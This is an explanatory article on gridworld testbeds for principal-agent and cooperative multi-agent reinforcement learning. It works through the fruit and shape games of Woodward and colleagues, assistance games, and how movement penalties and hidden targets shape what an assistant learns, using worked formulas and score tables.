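# Gridworld testbeds for principal-agent and cooperative multi-agent learning

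## What is a gridworld testbed, and who is the principal?

A gridworld is a simulated grid of cells in which agents act in discrete steps, usually by moving to an adjacent cell. Researchers use gridworlds to study reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Many gridworlds have more than one learner. In some of these, one agent, the principal, has a goal that the other agents serve, either because they receive the same reward as the principal or because the principal pays them. These gridworlds are testbeds for cooperation and delegation because researchers can follow every move and see how one agent comes to work on another's behalf.

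### A game with lemons and plums

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) built a typical gridworld testbed in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*. Two agents move simultaneously on a five-by-five grid containing ten pieces of fruit. In each round, either lemons or plums are the rewarded fruit. Only the principal observes which, and the other agent, the assistant, has to infer it. When either agent enters a cell with a fruit, the fruit disappears and both agents score +1 if it is the rewarded kind or −1 if it is the other. After ten steps, a new round begins with a new layout. The agents cannot communicate, and the training procedure withholds the score until the round ends, so the assistant has little evidence beyond whether and where the principal moves.

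Most of the field's vocabulary applies to this game. The state consists of where both agents stand, which fruits remain and which kind counts at a given moment. An observation is what one agent can see of the state. An action is a step in one of the four directions or no step at all. The reward is the number that the environment computes after each step, and it is a joint reward because both agents receive the same number. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. An episode is one run of the game from its starting state to its end, here ten steps. The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a lemon nine steps away is worth $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, of a lemon now.

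### The formal definition

Woodward and colleagues treat each task as a cooperative partially observable Markov game. For $N$ agents, the game has these parts:

- a set of states $S$;
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A^i$ and a set of observations $\Omega^i$;
- a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all agents;
- a single reward function $R$, which turns the state and the agents' actions into the joint reward $r_t$;
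- for each agent, an observation function $O^i$, which determines what that agent sees in a given state;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the current actions, however the agents got there. "Partially observable" means that no agent need see the whole state, and "cooperative" that there is one reward function for everybody. The agents' task is to find the policies $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^N$ that maximise the expected discounted sum of joint reward:

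$$\max_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^N} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The expectation is taken over the layout of the fruit, which kind of fruit counts, and any randomness in the policies or the environment. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines essentially the same object and calls it a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The policies are decentralised in that each agent must choose its actions using only its own past actions and observations.

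This definition does not specify which agent is the principal. In the fruit game, the two agents differ only in their observation functions, because the principal can observe which kind of fruit counts and the assistant cannot. The reward is the same whichever agent picks up the lemon, so the principal loses nothing if the assistant does all the collecting.

### How the agents learn

The basic method is Q-learning. For each situation and each action, the agent keeps an estimate, the Q-value, of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step, it moves this estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the new situation. An agent that steps onto a lemon learns that this step was worth 1. Some episodes later it learns that the cell before it was worth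 nearly 1, and so on back along the path. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes moves at random to discover alternatives; Woodward and colleagues set that chance at 5 per cent during training. Amato notes that Q-learning provably converges for a single agent that sees the full state, given enough exploration and a shrinking learning rate. The proof does not cover two agents that learn at once, because each faces a partner whose behaviour keeps changing. When there are too many situations for a table, a neural network estimates the Q-values instead.

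The assistant also needs memory. A picture of the grid at step six does not show that the principal walked past two plums at step three. A recurrent neural network provides this memory by carrying a set of internal numbers from one step to the next and updating them with each observation, so that they come to summarise the history. Amato points out that a policy which reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history. In the fruit game and its relatives, the network's weights change over many thousands of episodes as the assistant learns the general skill of reading the principal, while the internal numbers change within ten steps and store what it has gathered about the current round. Woodward and colleagues reset these numbers to zero at the start of every episode. When they gave the assistant a network without memory, in a version of the game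 with shapes instead of fruit, it wandered about the grid and never collected an object.

### Two meanings of "principal"

The word has two sources, and they bring different problems with them.

One source is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined as a game between "a human or principal" and a robot. The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a reward parameter $\theta$, which encodes what the principal wants. Only the principal observes $\theta$, but both players know how likely each value was. Both then see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, the two actions and $\theta$. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the same structure and calls it an assistance game, which is now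 the usual name. In the fruit game, $\theta$ has two values, lemons and plums. Woodward and colleagues' setup differs from the assistance game in that the agents have no direct access to each other's actions and part of the grid may be hidden.

The difficulty is that the robot doesn't know what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example about office supplies. A human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. Suppose the robot starts out thinking every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the true value is 0.52. If the human considers only her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that sees two paperclips will reasonably conclude that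 she prefers them and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she had made one of each, the robot could have inferred that she was nearly indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50. She would give up 0.04 on her own items and gain 3.2 on the robot's. The paper's general result is that the best joint strategy usually requires the human to act differently than she would alone. The shared reward is enough to give the principal a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, so neither behavior has to be written into the objective.

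That signal works only if the assistant interprets it as the principal intended. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes this precise by noting that what the assistant should believe after a move depends on the principal's entire policy, including what the principal would have done with a different goal. For example, a step to the left signals that the principal wants plums only if a principal who wanted lemons would have moved somewhere else.

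The assistant's task can be hard even when it shares the human's goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version in which, each round, the human sees a preference and acts, then the assistant sees the action and responds. Each human action both earns reward and signals the preference. With two possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are $5^2 \cdot 5^5 = 78{,}125$ pairs of policies, few enough for a computer to try them all. With ten preferences there are about 30 billion. The paper proves that no algorithm with practical running time can guarantee, over the long run, more than $1 - 1/e$ (about 63 per cent) of what the best pair would earn, unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists think are distinct turn out to be the same. This limit concerns the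 worst case as problems grow, so it need not apply to a small grid.

The other source is economics, where the principal is somebody who pays. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) uses the textbook model. Economists call the paid party the agent, but "worker" is clearer on a grid where every learner is an agent. The worker chooses among actions that take different amounts of effort, and left to itself it picks the one that takes the least. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, so it can influence the choice only through a contract, a promise to pay given amounts for given outcomes.

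People probably confuse the two settings because one party lacks information in each. In an assistance game, the assistant does not know the principal's goal, while in the economic model, the principal does not know what the worker did. If an assistant were told exactly what the principal wants, it would only have to coordinate its moves with the principal's. Telling a worker the same thing would not solve the incentive problem, because the worker would still bear the burden of the effort and have no reason to make it until the principal pays.

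Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw this contrast too. Economists model people, who have desires of their own, whereas in AI, they argue, misalignment arises entirely from missing information, because designers who could write down the correct reward function could program it into the machine. This is true by definition in an assistance game, where the designer gives both agents the same reward. It applies less well to the agents Ivanov and colleagues are concerned with, which different owners have trained for different ends. Incentive problems can also come from the principals. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, consider a robot that serves several humans and maximises the sum of their payoffs. The robot has no interests of its own, but each human may have a motive to mislead it about their preferences.

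Many cooperative grids have no principal. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) uses a grid with a wall down the middle and one corridor through it. Each of the two agents has its own target cell. The team loses 1 point per step, and the episode ends with a reward of 10 when both agents stand on their targets. Neither agent serves or rewards the other. They have to coordinate who goes through the corridor first, with each acting on its own observations. Amato's textbook is about teams of this kind, and the learning methods are largely the same as for an assistant and its principal.

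### Why grids, and at what price

On a small grid, researchers can often compute the best possible team performance. In the fruit game with one fixed layout, two agents on 25 cells have at most 625 joint positions, and ten fruits can be present or gone in 1,024 combinations, which makes up to 640,000 arrangements. If both agents know which fruit counts and see the whole grid, standard methods can solve a problem of this size. If only the principal knows, the computation is harder but may still be feasible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game reduces to a decision problem for a single imaginary coordinator, with one hidden state for each combination of original state and possible goal, or up to 1.28 million here. They also prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about $\theta$. With two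 fruits, that belief is just the probability that lemons count. They caution that the reduced problem can still be very hard, partly because the coordinator has many more actions to choose from.

The reduction applies only when $\theta$ is the only private information. If each agent also sees things on the grid that the other does not, the general problem returns, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. Under his method of counting policies, an agent with five actions, ten steps and two distinguishable observations per step has 1,023 possible histories to plan for, and therefore $5^{1023}$ policies, a number with more than 700 digits. A grid that looks small can therefore be hard to solve, as Ivanov and colleagues also note about the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins for 50 steps on a seven-by-seven grid. When nobody can compute the optimum, researchers use reference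 scores instead. The solo baseline is the score of a principal trained to act alone, and the oracle baseline is the score of a team whose assistant knows the goal from the start.

Gridworlds also take little compute, so researchers can repeat an experiment often enough to distinguish a real effect from chance. Woodward and colleagues trained ten separate pairs of agents for each experiment and generally tested them on 100 tasks unseen in training. Sintes and colleagues average ten runs for their learning curves. Repetition matters more with two learners than with one, because two agents trained together can settle on habits that the next pair does not share.

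A designer can change one thing in a gridworld and leave the rest alone, which would be much harder with robots in a warehouse. Two of Woodward and colleagues' experiments differ only in the penalty for a move by the principal. To test whether it matters if an agent sees late or acts late, Sintes and colleagues delayed either the observations or the actions of one of their two agents by three steps. When the agents could pass through each other, the two kinds of delay led to matching learning curves, after one correction to the learning rule. When collisions were switched on, the curves diverged, and the team with delayed actions ended up with the better joint policy. Sintes and colleagues note that this ranking is specific to their environment and might reverse in another.

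As their caveat suggests, a drawback of the method is that the designer chooses what can be learned. The fruit game has no action for asking, so the assistant can ask only by moving. Woodward and colleagues chose this design in the hope that people would understand purely physical signals. A wrong fruit subtracts as much reward as a right one adds, so if both kinds are equally likely to be right, a blind guess earns zero on average and the assistant gains only by attending to the principal. If wrong fruit had carried no penalty, an assistant could have scored well by grabbing everything in reach, without learning anything about the principal. Woodward and colleagues also concede that a trained assistant can learn only from behaviours that emerged during its training, and a person may behave in other ways.

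The designer also chooses the set of goals. Laidlaw and colleagues object that earlier assistance games, including the fruit game, had around ten possible goals or fewer, and that these were unrealistic, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Their environment, a building task modelled on the video game Minecraft, has about $10^{400}$ possible goals. An assistant choosing between lemons and plums needs one bit of information, which the principal can supply with a single informative step. Picking out one goal among $10^{400}$ would take about 1,300 bits if all were equally likely. Houses are regular enough that the assistant can guess much of the rest from a part, but it has to learn those regularities, which it can't do by practising with two kinds of fruit.

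## How is a grid designed so that only the principal knows the task?

To hide the task from the assistant, a designer must remove it from what the assistant sees and also prevent the assistant from working out which objects count using its score, the layout of the grid, or what counted in the previous episode. If any of these methods worked, the assistant would have no reason to watch the principal. Woodward and colleagues blocked all three, so the assistant's only evidence is what the principal does.

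### What each agent sees

Most of their experiments use plain shapes of two classes instead of lemons and plums. Each agent receives the grid as eight binary digits per cell. Four show whether the agent can see the cell and whether the principal, the assistant or an object is in it. Two give the object's class, with 10 for one shape and 01 for the other. The last two show in the same way whether the object belongs to the target class, which the agents are supposed to collect.

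In the simplest experiment, both agents see the whole five-by-five grid, but the environment sets the last two digits for each cell to zero in the assistant's copy. The full description has 200 digits, and when the grid holds ten objects, the two copies differ in exactly ten digits, one per object. All ten encode the same fact, which of the two classes is the target. In the version with fruit, each agent gets a colour picture centred on itself, and the principal also gets two digits that identify the fruit to collect.

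The assistant must not see its score during the episode either. If it did, it could identify the target class by stepping onto a single object, without learning anything from the principal. A score of +1 would mean that the object's class is the target, and −1 would mean that the other class is.

The target also has to vary between episodes. If it were always squares, the assistant would learn during training to collect squares regardless of what the principal did. Woodward and colleagues therefore draw a new task for every episode, consisting of a placement of objects and a target class. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *OvercookedV2* that when an environment always starts in the same state and always responds to the same actions in the same way, some fixed sequence of moves is optimal, regardless of what the agents can observe.

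The agents have no channel for messages, so the principal can reveal the task only through behaviour on the grid. Woodward and colleagues point out that agents with such a channel tend to invent codes that people find hard to interpret.

### The five configurations

Woodward and colleagues ran four experiments, the first in two versions. They differ as follows:

| Experiment | Penalty per move by the principal | Grid | Objects | Observation | Window (radius) |
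|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 5×5 | 10 | binary digits | whole grid |
| 1B | −0.4 | 5×5 | 10 | binary digits | whole grid |
| 2 | 0 | 5×5 | 10 | binary digits | 1 cell |
| 3 | −0.1 | 3×1, L-shaped | 1 | binary digits | 1 cell |
| 4 | 0 | 5×5 | 10 | 64×64 colour picture | about 2 cells |

The movement penalty reduces the reward that both agents share each time the principal takes a step. The team therefore loses more reward when the principal moves to show the assistant something, though the penalty itself hides no information. The size of the grid and the number of objects determine how much reward the team can get once the assistant knows the target.

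The type of observation determines how much the network must learn before it can use its input. Binary digits already encode objects' positions and classes, whereas a network given a picture must first learn to recognise a lemon. With either type, the assistant starts with no information about which object is the target.

The window limits how far each agent can see. With a radius of one cell, an agent in the centre of the five-by-five grid sees nine of the 25 cells, and an agent in a corner sees four. With a radius of two, an agent sees all 25 cells from the centre and nine from a corner. For cells outside the window, all eight digits are zero, including the one that would show the other agent.

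In half of Experiment 3's tasks, the assistant does receive the two digits about the target, a detail the table leaves out. Only the assistant can tell whether it has them. Woodward and colleagues added this uncertainty to discourage the principal from volunteering the answer, so that the assistant would have a reason to ask.

Only Experiments 1A and 1B make a clean comparison. Experiment 2 narrows the window but also places all the objects around the edge of the grid. Experiment 4 replaces the digits with pictures, but it also uses a different learning algorithm and stops the agents from sharing a cell (if both try to enter one, the principal gets it). If scores in either experiment differ from those in 1A, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the window or the pictures. The experiments are better read as showing that certain behaviours can arise than as measuring the effect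 of each setting.

### An earlier version in one dimension

In *Training an Interactive Helper*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) put a principal and an assistant, which they call the "prime" and the "helper", on a row of five cells. Each agent can move left, move right or stay. Objects of two classes appear alternately at the right and left ends, remain for nine steps and vanish. An episode lasts 100 steps and contains 20 objects, of which ten on average are good. The reward is +1 for a good object, −1 for a bad one and −0.1 for every step in which the principal moves.

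Here the assistant sees five digits per cell and the principal sees six. Their observations differ only in the sixth digit, which shows whether objects of the class in that cell are good to collect.

The main difference from the later five-by-five grid is timing, which makes the same information about the task worth much more on the row. There, the assistant can learn the task from the first object, with 19 more still to come. On the five-by-five grid, all ten objects are present from the start and the episode lasts only ten steps, so an assistant that watches the principal for three steps loses nearly a third of its collecting time.

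### What one bit is worth

With two equally likely classes, a blind pickup earns nothing on average:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0$$

An assistant that knows the target collects only the objects that match it and earns +1 for each, so its value as a collector depends entirely on that one bit of information.

If the assistant believes with probability $p$ that squares are the target, the expected value of a square is $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$. After a hint that makes squares 75 per cent likely to be the target, each square is worth half a point on average. The assistant can therefore start work before it is certain, although it may do better to wait if the principal is about to make the target clearer.

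For the team, blind help is actually worse than worthless. Some of the target objects that the assistant would pick up are ones the principal would have collected anyway. In experiment 1A a principal acting alone scored 4.0. If about five of the ten objects are targets, it collects roughly 80 per cent of them by itself. A blind pickup then adds a new point to the team's score only when the object is a target and the principal would have missed it, which gives

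$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = -0.4$$

This estimate is rough because it ignores the steps the principal saves when someone else collects a target. But it suggests that an assistant with no information should stay off the objects.

Changing the penalty or the number of classes can make the expected reward of a blind pickup nonzero. With two equally likely classes, reducing the penalty for a wrong object from one point to half a point would raise the expected reward to 0.25. With four equally likely classes, one target and a one-point penalty, it would be $\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4} = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the assistant would need two bits to identify the target.

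### What the three baselines measure

Woodward and colleagues compare their trained pairs with a solo baseline, an oracle baseline and a pair whose assistant has no memory. In experiment 1A, with free movement and the whole grid in view, the average scores were:

| Team | Joint reward | Collected by the principal | Collected by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal alone (solo baseline) | 4.0 | 4.0 | none present |
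| Assistant without memory | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained pair | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Assistant sees the target (oracle baseline) | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The trained pair scored 0.6 more than the solo baseline. This gain is good evidence that the assistant identified the target, because in this game a collector that doesn't know the target adds nothing on average. The same gain would be weak evidence of communication in many other games, where an extra collector is useful whether or not it understands the principal.

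The agents in the oracle pair still have to divide the grid, so the difference of 0.3 between the oracle pair and the trained pair is roughly what the trained pair loses by having to find out the target during the episode. This loss includes the steps the assistant spends waiting and any steps the principal spends making the target clear. Each agent in the oracle pair collects about half of the total, while the assistant in the trained pair collects much less than half, as expected of an agent that starts late.

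Comparing the solo and oracle baselines shows that the hidden bit is worth about 0.9 points to the team. This is far less than the roughly five points an informed assistant could collect on an empty grid with enough time, because the principal can do most of the work itself. The trained pairs recovered about two-thirds of the 0.9 points, but that fraction is approximate because the scores have margins of 0.1 to 0.2. The oracle score also comes from training, so it isn't a proven maximum.

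When the assistant had no memory, the team's score was statistically indistinguishable from the solo baseline. Memory was the only thing removed, so the normal assistant's contribution in this experiment must have depended on what it remembered from earlier steps. The result doesn't hold in every configuration, since even the assistant without memory collected something when the principal's moves carried a penalty.

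In the one-dimensional game, the principal scores 5.99 points alone and 9.29 with the assistant. The only other comparison is the maximum implied by the rules, which is ten points on average, because there are ten good objects on average and the principal incurs no penalty if it never moves. Part of the gain over playing alone comes from movement penalties the principal avoids, so the gain overstates how much the assistant adds by collecting objects.

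### Why the test layouts must be new

Each task pairs a layout with a target, so the assistant could also learn the target from the layout, without watching the principal. Suppose one arrangement of squares and circles appears in training only with squares as the target. A large enough network could memorise the target for that arrangement. It would then score well on that layout, and an observer would probably credit it with understanding the principal. On a layout it has never seen, the assistant has no memorised answer to use and has to rely on the principal's behaviour.

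That is why Woodward and colleagues tested their pairs on unseen tasks. If both agents start in the centre and the objects may lie in any of the other 24 cells, there are about two million ways to place ten objects. If each object's class is also chosen independently at random, and then the target, there are about four billion possible tasks. Training in experiments 1 to 3 ran for 150,000 updates of 100 episodes each, so its 15 million episodes could cover less than half a per cent of these tasks.

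Experiment 3 is an exception, because it has only eight tasks and the agents are tested on the ones they trained on. Two classes of object, two possible targets, and an assistant that either sees the target or doesn't would give eight tasks. If the tasks are made up this way, each shape is good in half of them and bad in the other half, so memorising the layout wouldn't help. The assistant still needs the principal, but the experiment can't show whether what it learned would work on new tasks.

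New layouts are a limited test of how well the assistant generalizes, because they come from the same generator as the training layouts and the assistant still works with the partner it trained with. Bahrpeyma, Heik and Reichelt (2026) acknowledge the first limit in *AssemblyGrid v1*, a simulated factory in which robots stand on a grid. Their 50 test instances are new draws from the same scenario generator, and they do not count these as a test of transfer to new layouts, production recipes or scales.

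### Settings in current grid suites

Researchers now usually take a grid from a published suite and adjust its settings. Some settings change what an agent can know, while others only change how long it takes to find out. If an agent with unlimited time could find what it needs by exploring the grid alone, the setting only lengthens the search. In the shape game, the agent can't find the target class this way because only the principal reveals it.

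The closest current relative of the shape game is OvercookedV2, a grid version of a cooking video game in which agents carry ingredients to pots and deliver dishes. Gessler and colleagues added a setting for the radius of each agent's view, but they write that this alone is not enough to make hidden information matter. They therefore added a recipe, which the environment draws at random, and a block that displays it only to agents nearby. In a layout with separate rooms, one agent can see the block and the other can't. A designer can also:

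- draw a new recipe after each successful delivery, so that what the other agent has learned goes out of date;
- charge for wrong deliveries, without which an agent that guesses between two recipes would earn half the reward on average;
- install a button that shows the recipe to everyone nearby, at a price;
- signal when a delivery was correct, which lets an agent learn the recipe by trial and error.

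The Demo Cook layouts have neither the button nor the signal, so an agent that can't see the recipe has to infer it from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026) used one of these layouts to test agents that also share where their attention lies. The agents share attention only over the part of the kitchen that the receiving agent can see, because attention to the recipe block would otherwise reveal the recipe.

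Level-Based Foraging has no principal. Agents move around a grid collecting food, and each agent and piece of food has a level. A group can collect a piece of food only if its members' levels add up to at least the food's level, so agents of levels 1 and 2 can collect level 3 food together but not separately. *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the environment as drawing new levels and positions for each episode. In the cooperative mode, collecting any piece of food takes all the agents at once. The levels determine how many agents must coordinate on where to go, but they don't give any agent a private goal.

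Each agent sees the whole map by default, but a flag in the scenario's name can limit its sight, according to *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Wu and Wu, 2025) explains that a range of 1 gives a view of three by three cells and a range of 2 gives five by five. The agent receives each item as two coordinates and a level. In an example from *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), a piece of food beyond the agent's sight is recorded as −1, −1, 0.

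In Level-Based Foraging, a shorter sight range mostly lengthens the search for food, because food stays where it is until somebody lifts it and an agent can go and look. The shorter range also hides the movements of other agents, which is a bigger problem when an assistant has a principal to watch. If the principal steps away from a circle while the assistant is out of range, the assistant can't recover that information by walking over later.

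In AssemblyGrid, every robot has the recipe information it needs for its own choices but doesn't know what the others are about to do. The robots stay in place and pass material to their neighbours. Some production steps need a coalition, a temporary group of up to four adjacent robots that carries out one operation. A coalition starts work only if every member has chosen the same operation with the same partners, and a robot's choice lapses if the operation hasn't started within four rounds. Each robot observes only its immediate neighbourhood and can't send messages. For each operation it could join, it sees what fraction of the required robots have signed up (0.5 if two of four have), but not which ones.

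A larger coalition makes the information problem harder because a robot can't discover another robot's next choice by searching. If each robot independently picked the right operation half the time, two robots would both choose it in one round out of four, and four robots would all choose it in one out of 16. A larger grid mainly lengthens the route. Material enters on the left and leaves on the right, so it needs at least four handovers on the smallest grid (five columns) and seven on the largest (eight columns).

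The suite's difficulty levels mix these effects. Between the easy and hard coalition scenarios, the largest required group grows from two robots to four, the grid grows from 5×6 to 6×8, and the number of products allowed in progress falls from four to one. Bahrpeyma and colleagues say that a level may change several settings together and that differences between levels describe whole scenarios. A lower score on the hard level therefore doesn't show that larger coalitions caused the difficulty. Their separate study of geometry is better suited to isolating the effect of one setting, because it changes only how close two activities may come before they count as in conflict.

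Faster simulation shortens training but doesn't change the information or the search. In *JaxMARL*, Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) rewrote a range of multi-agent environments, including the original Overcooked and the Coin Game, to run on graphics processors. With agents that moved at random, one copy of the original Overcooked ran at about 1,900 steps per second, while 10,000 copies of the new version ran at a combined rate of about 17 million steps per second. Each of Woodward and colleagues' longer training runs took 150 million steps. Simulating that many steps would take about 22 hours at the first speed and about nine seconds at the second, though updating the networks would add time to both. The gain comes from running many copies at once, as a single copy of the new Coin Game is slower than the original.

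At such speeds, researchers have less excuse for testing in only one environment. Rutherford and colleagues cite a survey of 75 recent papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which found that half used only one environment and another 30 per cent used only two.

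## What does a movement penalty change?

A movement penalty makes the principal's own steps expensive. Suppose that every move by the principal costs the team $c$ points and that a target object earns 1 point. For a principal acting alone, an object $d$ moves away is then worth

$$1 - cd$$

Woodward and colleagues set $c$ to 0.4 in experiment 1B, so an object is worth +0.6 at one move, +0.2 at two moves and −0.2 at three. Both agents start in the centre of the five-by-five grid, and only 12 of the other 24 cells lie within two moves of it. On average, half of the targets are therefore too far away to justify a separate trip. A longer walk can still give a net gain if it passes several targets. For example, collecting two targets that lie three and four moves along the same path earns 2 points and incurs a movement penalty of 1.6.

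The principal's pickup is less valuable when the assistant knows the target, because the assistant may collect the object anyway. If it would do so with probability $r$, the pickup adds only $1 - r$ to the team's score, for a net value of $(1 - r) - cd$. When movement was free, a principal acting alone collected roughly 80 per cent of the targets. If an informed assistant does equally well, $r$ is 0.8, and picking up even an object next to the principal has a net value of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. This estimate ignores the steps that the pickup saves the assistant, but it suggests that the principal should usually stay where it is once the assistant knows the target.

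### When a demonstration pays for itself

The principal can also move in order to inform the assistant. Suppose a demonstration takes $m$ moves and collects $b$ target objects, and the assistant then earns $\Delta$ more points than it would have earned without it. The demonstration pays if

$$b + \Delta > cm$$

With a penalty of 0.4 points per move, stepping onto an adjacent target gives a net gain even if the assistant learns nothing from it. Fetching a target three moves away incurs a penalty of 1.2 points, 0.2 more than the target is worth, so it is worthwhile only if the assistant gains more than 0.2 extra points as a result. A step that collects nothing is worthwhile only if it leads the assistant to gain more than 0.4 extra points.

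A step does not have to tell the assistant much to offset its movement penalty. An assistant that believes with probability $p$ that squares are the target, and can still reach $k$ of them, gains about $k(2p - 1)$ by collecting them. An assistant that knew the target from the start earned 4.0 points in experiment 1B. With $k = 4$ on that basis, a single step offsets its penalty if it raises the assistant's confidence from 50 per cent to just over 55. An extra move that informs the assistant one step sooner also roughly offsets its penalty, since four points in ten steps is 0.4 per step.

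In one example from Experiment 3, with a penalty of 0.1 per move, the principal moved even though its own score averaged −0.1. The assistant's score averaged +0.5, so the team's combined average was +0.4.

The gain $\Delta$ counts only information that the assistant could not have got elsewhere. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) shows this with robots that evolved to find food and could signal to each other. When the robots had a compass that led them to the food, signalling fell below 1.5 per cent by generation 65 and to zero by generation 90. Switching the signal off or making it random did not change their performance.

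The principal can also inform the assistant without moving at all. Suppose there is a square next to the principal and no circle within reach. If squares are the target, the principal steps onto the square with probability $q$. If circles are the target, it stays put. An assistant that starts with even odds and sees the principal stay put should believe that circles are the target with probability

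$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - q)}$$

If the principal always takes an adjacent target, $q$ is 1 and the assistant can be certain. If the principal does so half the time, the assistant can be only 67 per cent sure. If it never does, standing still carries no information.

Woodward and colleagues show a test episode from experiment 1B in which the assistant learned the target from the principal's lack of movement. When movement is free, a principal that signals by standing still gives up objects it could have collected. A movement penalty of 0.4 reverses this, making it better for the principal to signal by standing still than by moving, though the assistant still has to spend time watching.

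### The same game with and without the charge

The average scores in experiments 1A and 1B were as follows, with the spread after each ± sign:

| Team | 1A: joint reward | 1A: principal | 1A: assistant | 1B: joint reward | 1B: principal | 1B: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal alone (solo baseline) | 4.0 ± 0.1 | 4.0 ± 0.1 | none present | 1.2 ± 0.1 | 1.2 ± 0.1 | none present |
| Assistant without memory | 4.1 ± 0.1 | 4.1 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.0 ± 0.4 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 1.3 ± 0.6 |
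| Trained pair | 4.6 ± 0.2 | 3.3 ± 0.2 | 1.3 ± 0.3 | 3.6 ± 0.1 | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 3.2 ± 0.1 |
| Assistant sees the target (oracle baseline) | 4.9 ± 0.2 | 2.5 ± 0.1 | 2.4 ± 0.1 | 4.0 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.0 ± 0.1 |

The principal's scores in 1B are net of what it paid to move.

The movement penalty reduced the lone principal's reward by 2.8 points. A principal that moved on all ten steps would lose 4.0 points, all that it earned in 1A, so it had to give up most of its movement. The trained pair lost only 1.0 point, because the assistant moves without penalty and took over most of the collecting. The assistant's share of the joint reward rose from 1.3 of 4.6 points (28 per cent) to 3.2 of 3.6 (89 per cent).

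The charge therefore lowers the total but raises the value of help. The best possible total can't rise, because any pair of policies scores at least as well without the charge as with it. The value of help is the pair's score minus the solo baseline, and it grew from 0.6 to 2.4 because the baseline fell much further than the pair's score. A designer can therefore increase the gain from an assistant by raising the charge, without improving the assistant. Even with the larger gain, the trained pair in 1B scored 3.6, less than the lone principal's 4.0 in 1A.

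In 1B, the oracle team's principal earned nothing and its assistant earned 4.0, the same as a lone principal in 1A. The team was in effect one agent that knew the target and could move without penalty. It earned 0.9 less than in 1A because it had lost the contribution of a second collector.

The trained pair scored 0.3 points less than the oracle team in 1A and 0.4 less in 1B because it had to find out the target. These gaps differ by little compared with the spreads, so the penalty did not clearly make the target harder to communicate. The principal in 1B averaged +0.4 itself, so it did not lose points by teaching. Collecting one adjacent target in two out of three episodes and standing still in the rest would give that average, as would other mixtures.

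The assistant without memory earned nothing in 1A and 1.3 in 1B. One possible reason is that a principal penalized for every step moves only when it has something to gain, so even an assistant that cannot remember the principal's path can infer more about the target from the principal's current position. The result varied a lot, though, and Woodward and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### How much of the gain is help?

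The one-dimensional game makes it possible to split the gain into two parts, because Woodward and colleagues counted the principal's moves there. The principal made 29.48 moves per episode alone and 3.98 with an assistant, at 0.1 points each. Adding these charges back to the joint reward gives the points from collecting objects:

| | Principal alone | With the assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
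| Points from objects | 8.94 | 9.69 | +0.75 |
| Cost of the principal's moves | −2.95 | −0.40 | +2.55 |
| Joint reward | 5.99 | 9.29 | +3.30 |

About 77 per cent of the gain comes from movement penalties that the principal no longer incurs. The lone principal already collected nearly nine of the ten points available, because no object on a row of five cells is more than four moves away and four moves reduce the score by only 0.4.

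Whether the whole 3.30 points count as help depends on what the movement penalty represents. If it represents effort that a person would rather avoid, an assistant that takes over the walking helps even when it collects nothing extra. The increase in what the team gets done is only 0.75 points. The total gain would also fall to 0.75 if the assistant made the 25.5 moves that the principal was spared and the team were penalized 0.1 for each, because those penalties would cancel the principal's saving.

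Woodward and colleagues added the movement penalty to make communication and delegation easy to see in the results. It does, but it also gives the principal a reason to stand still whether or not it is delegating.

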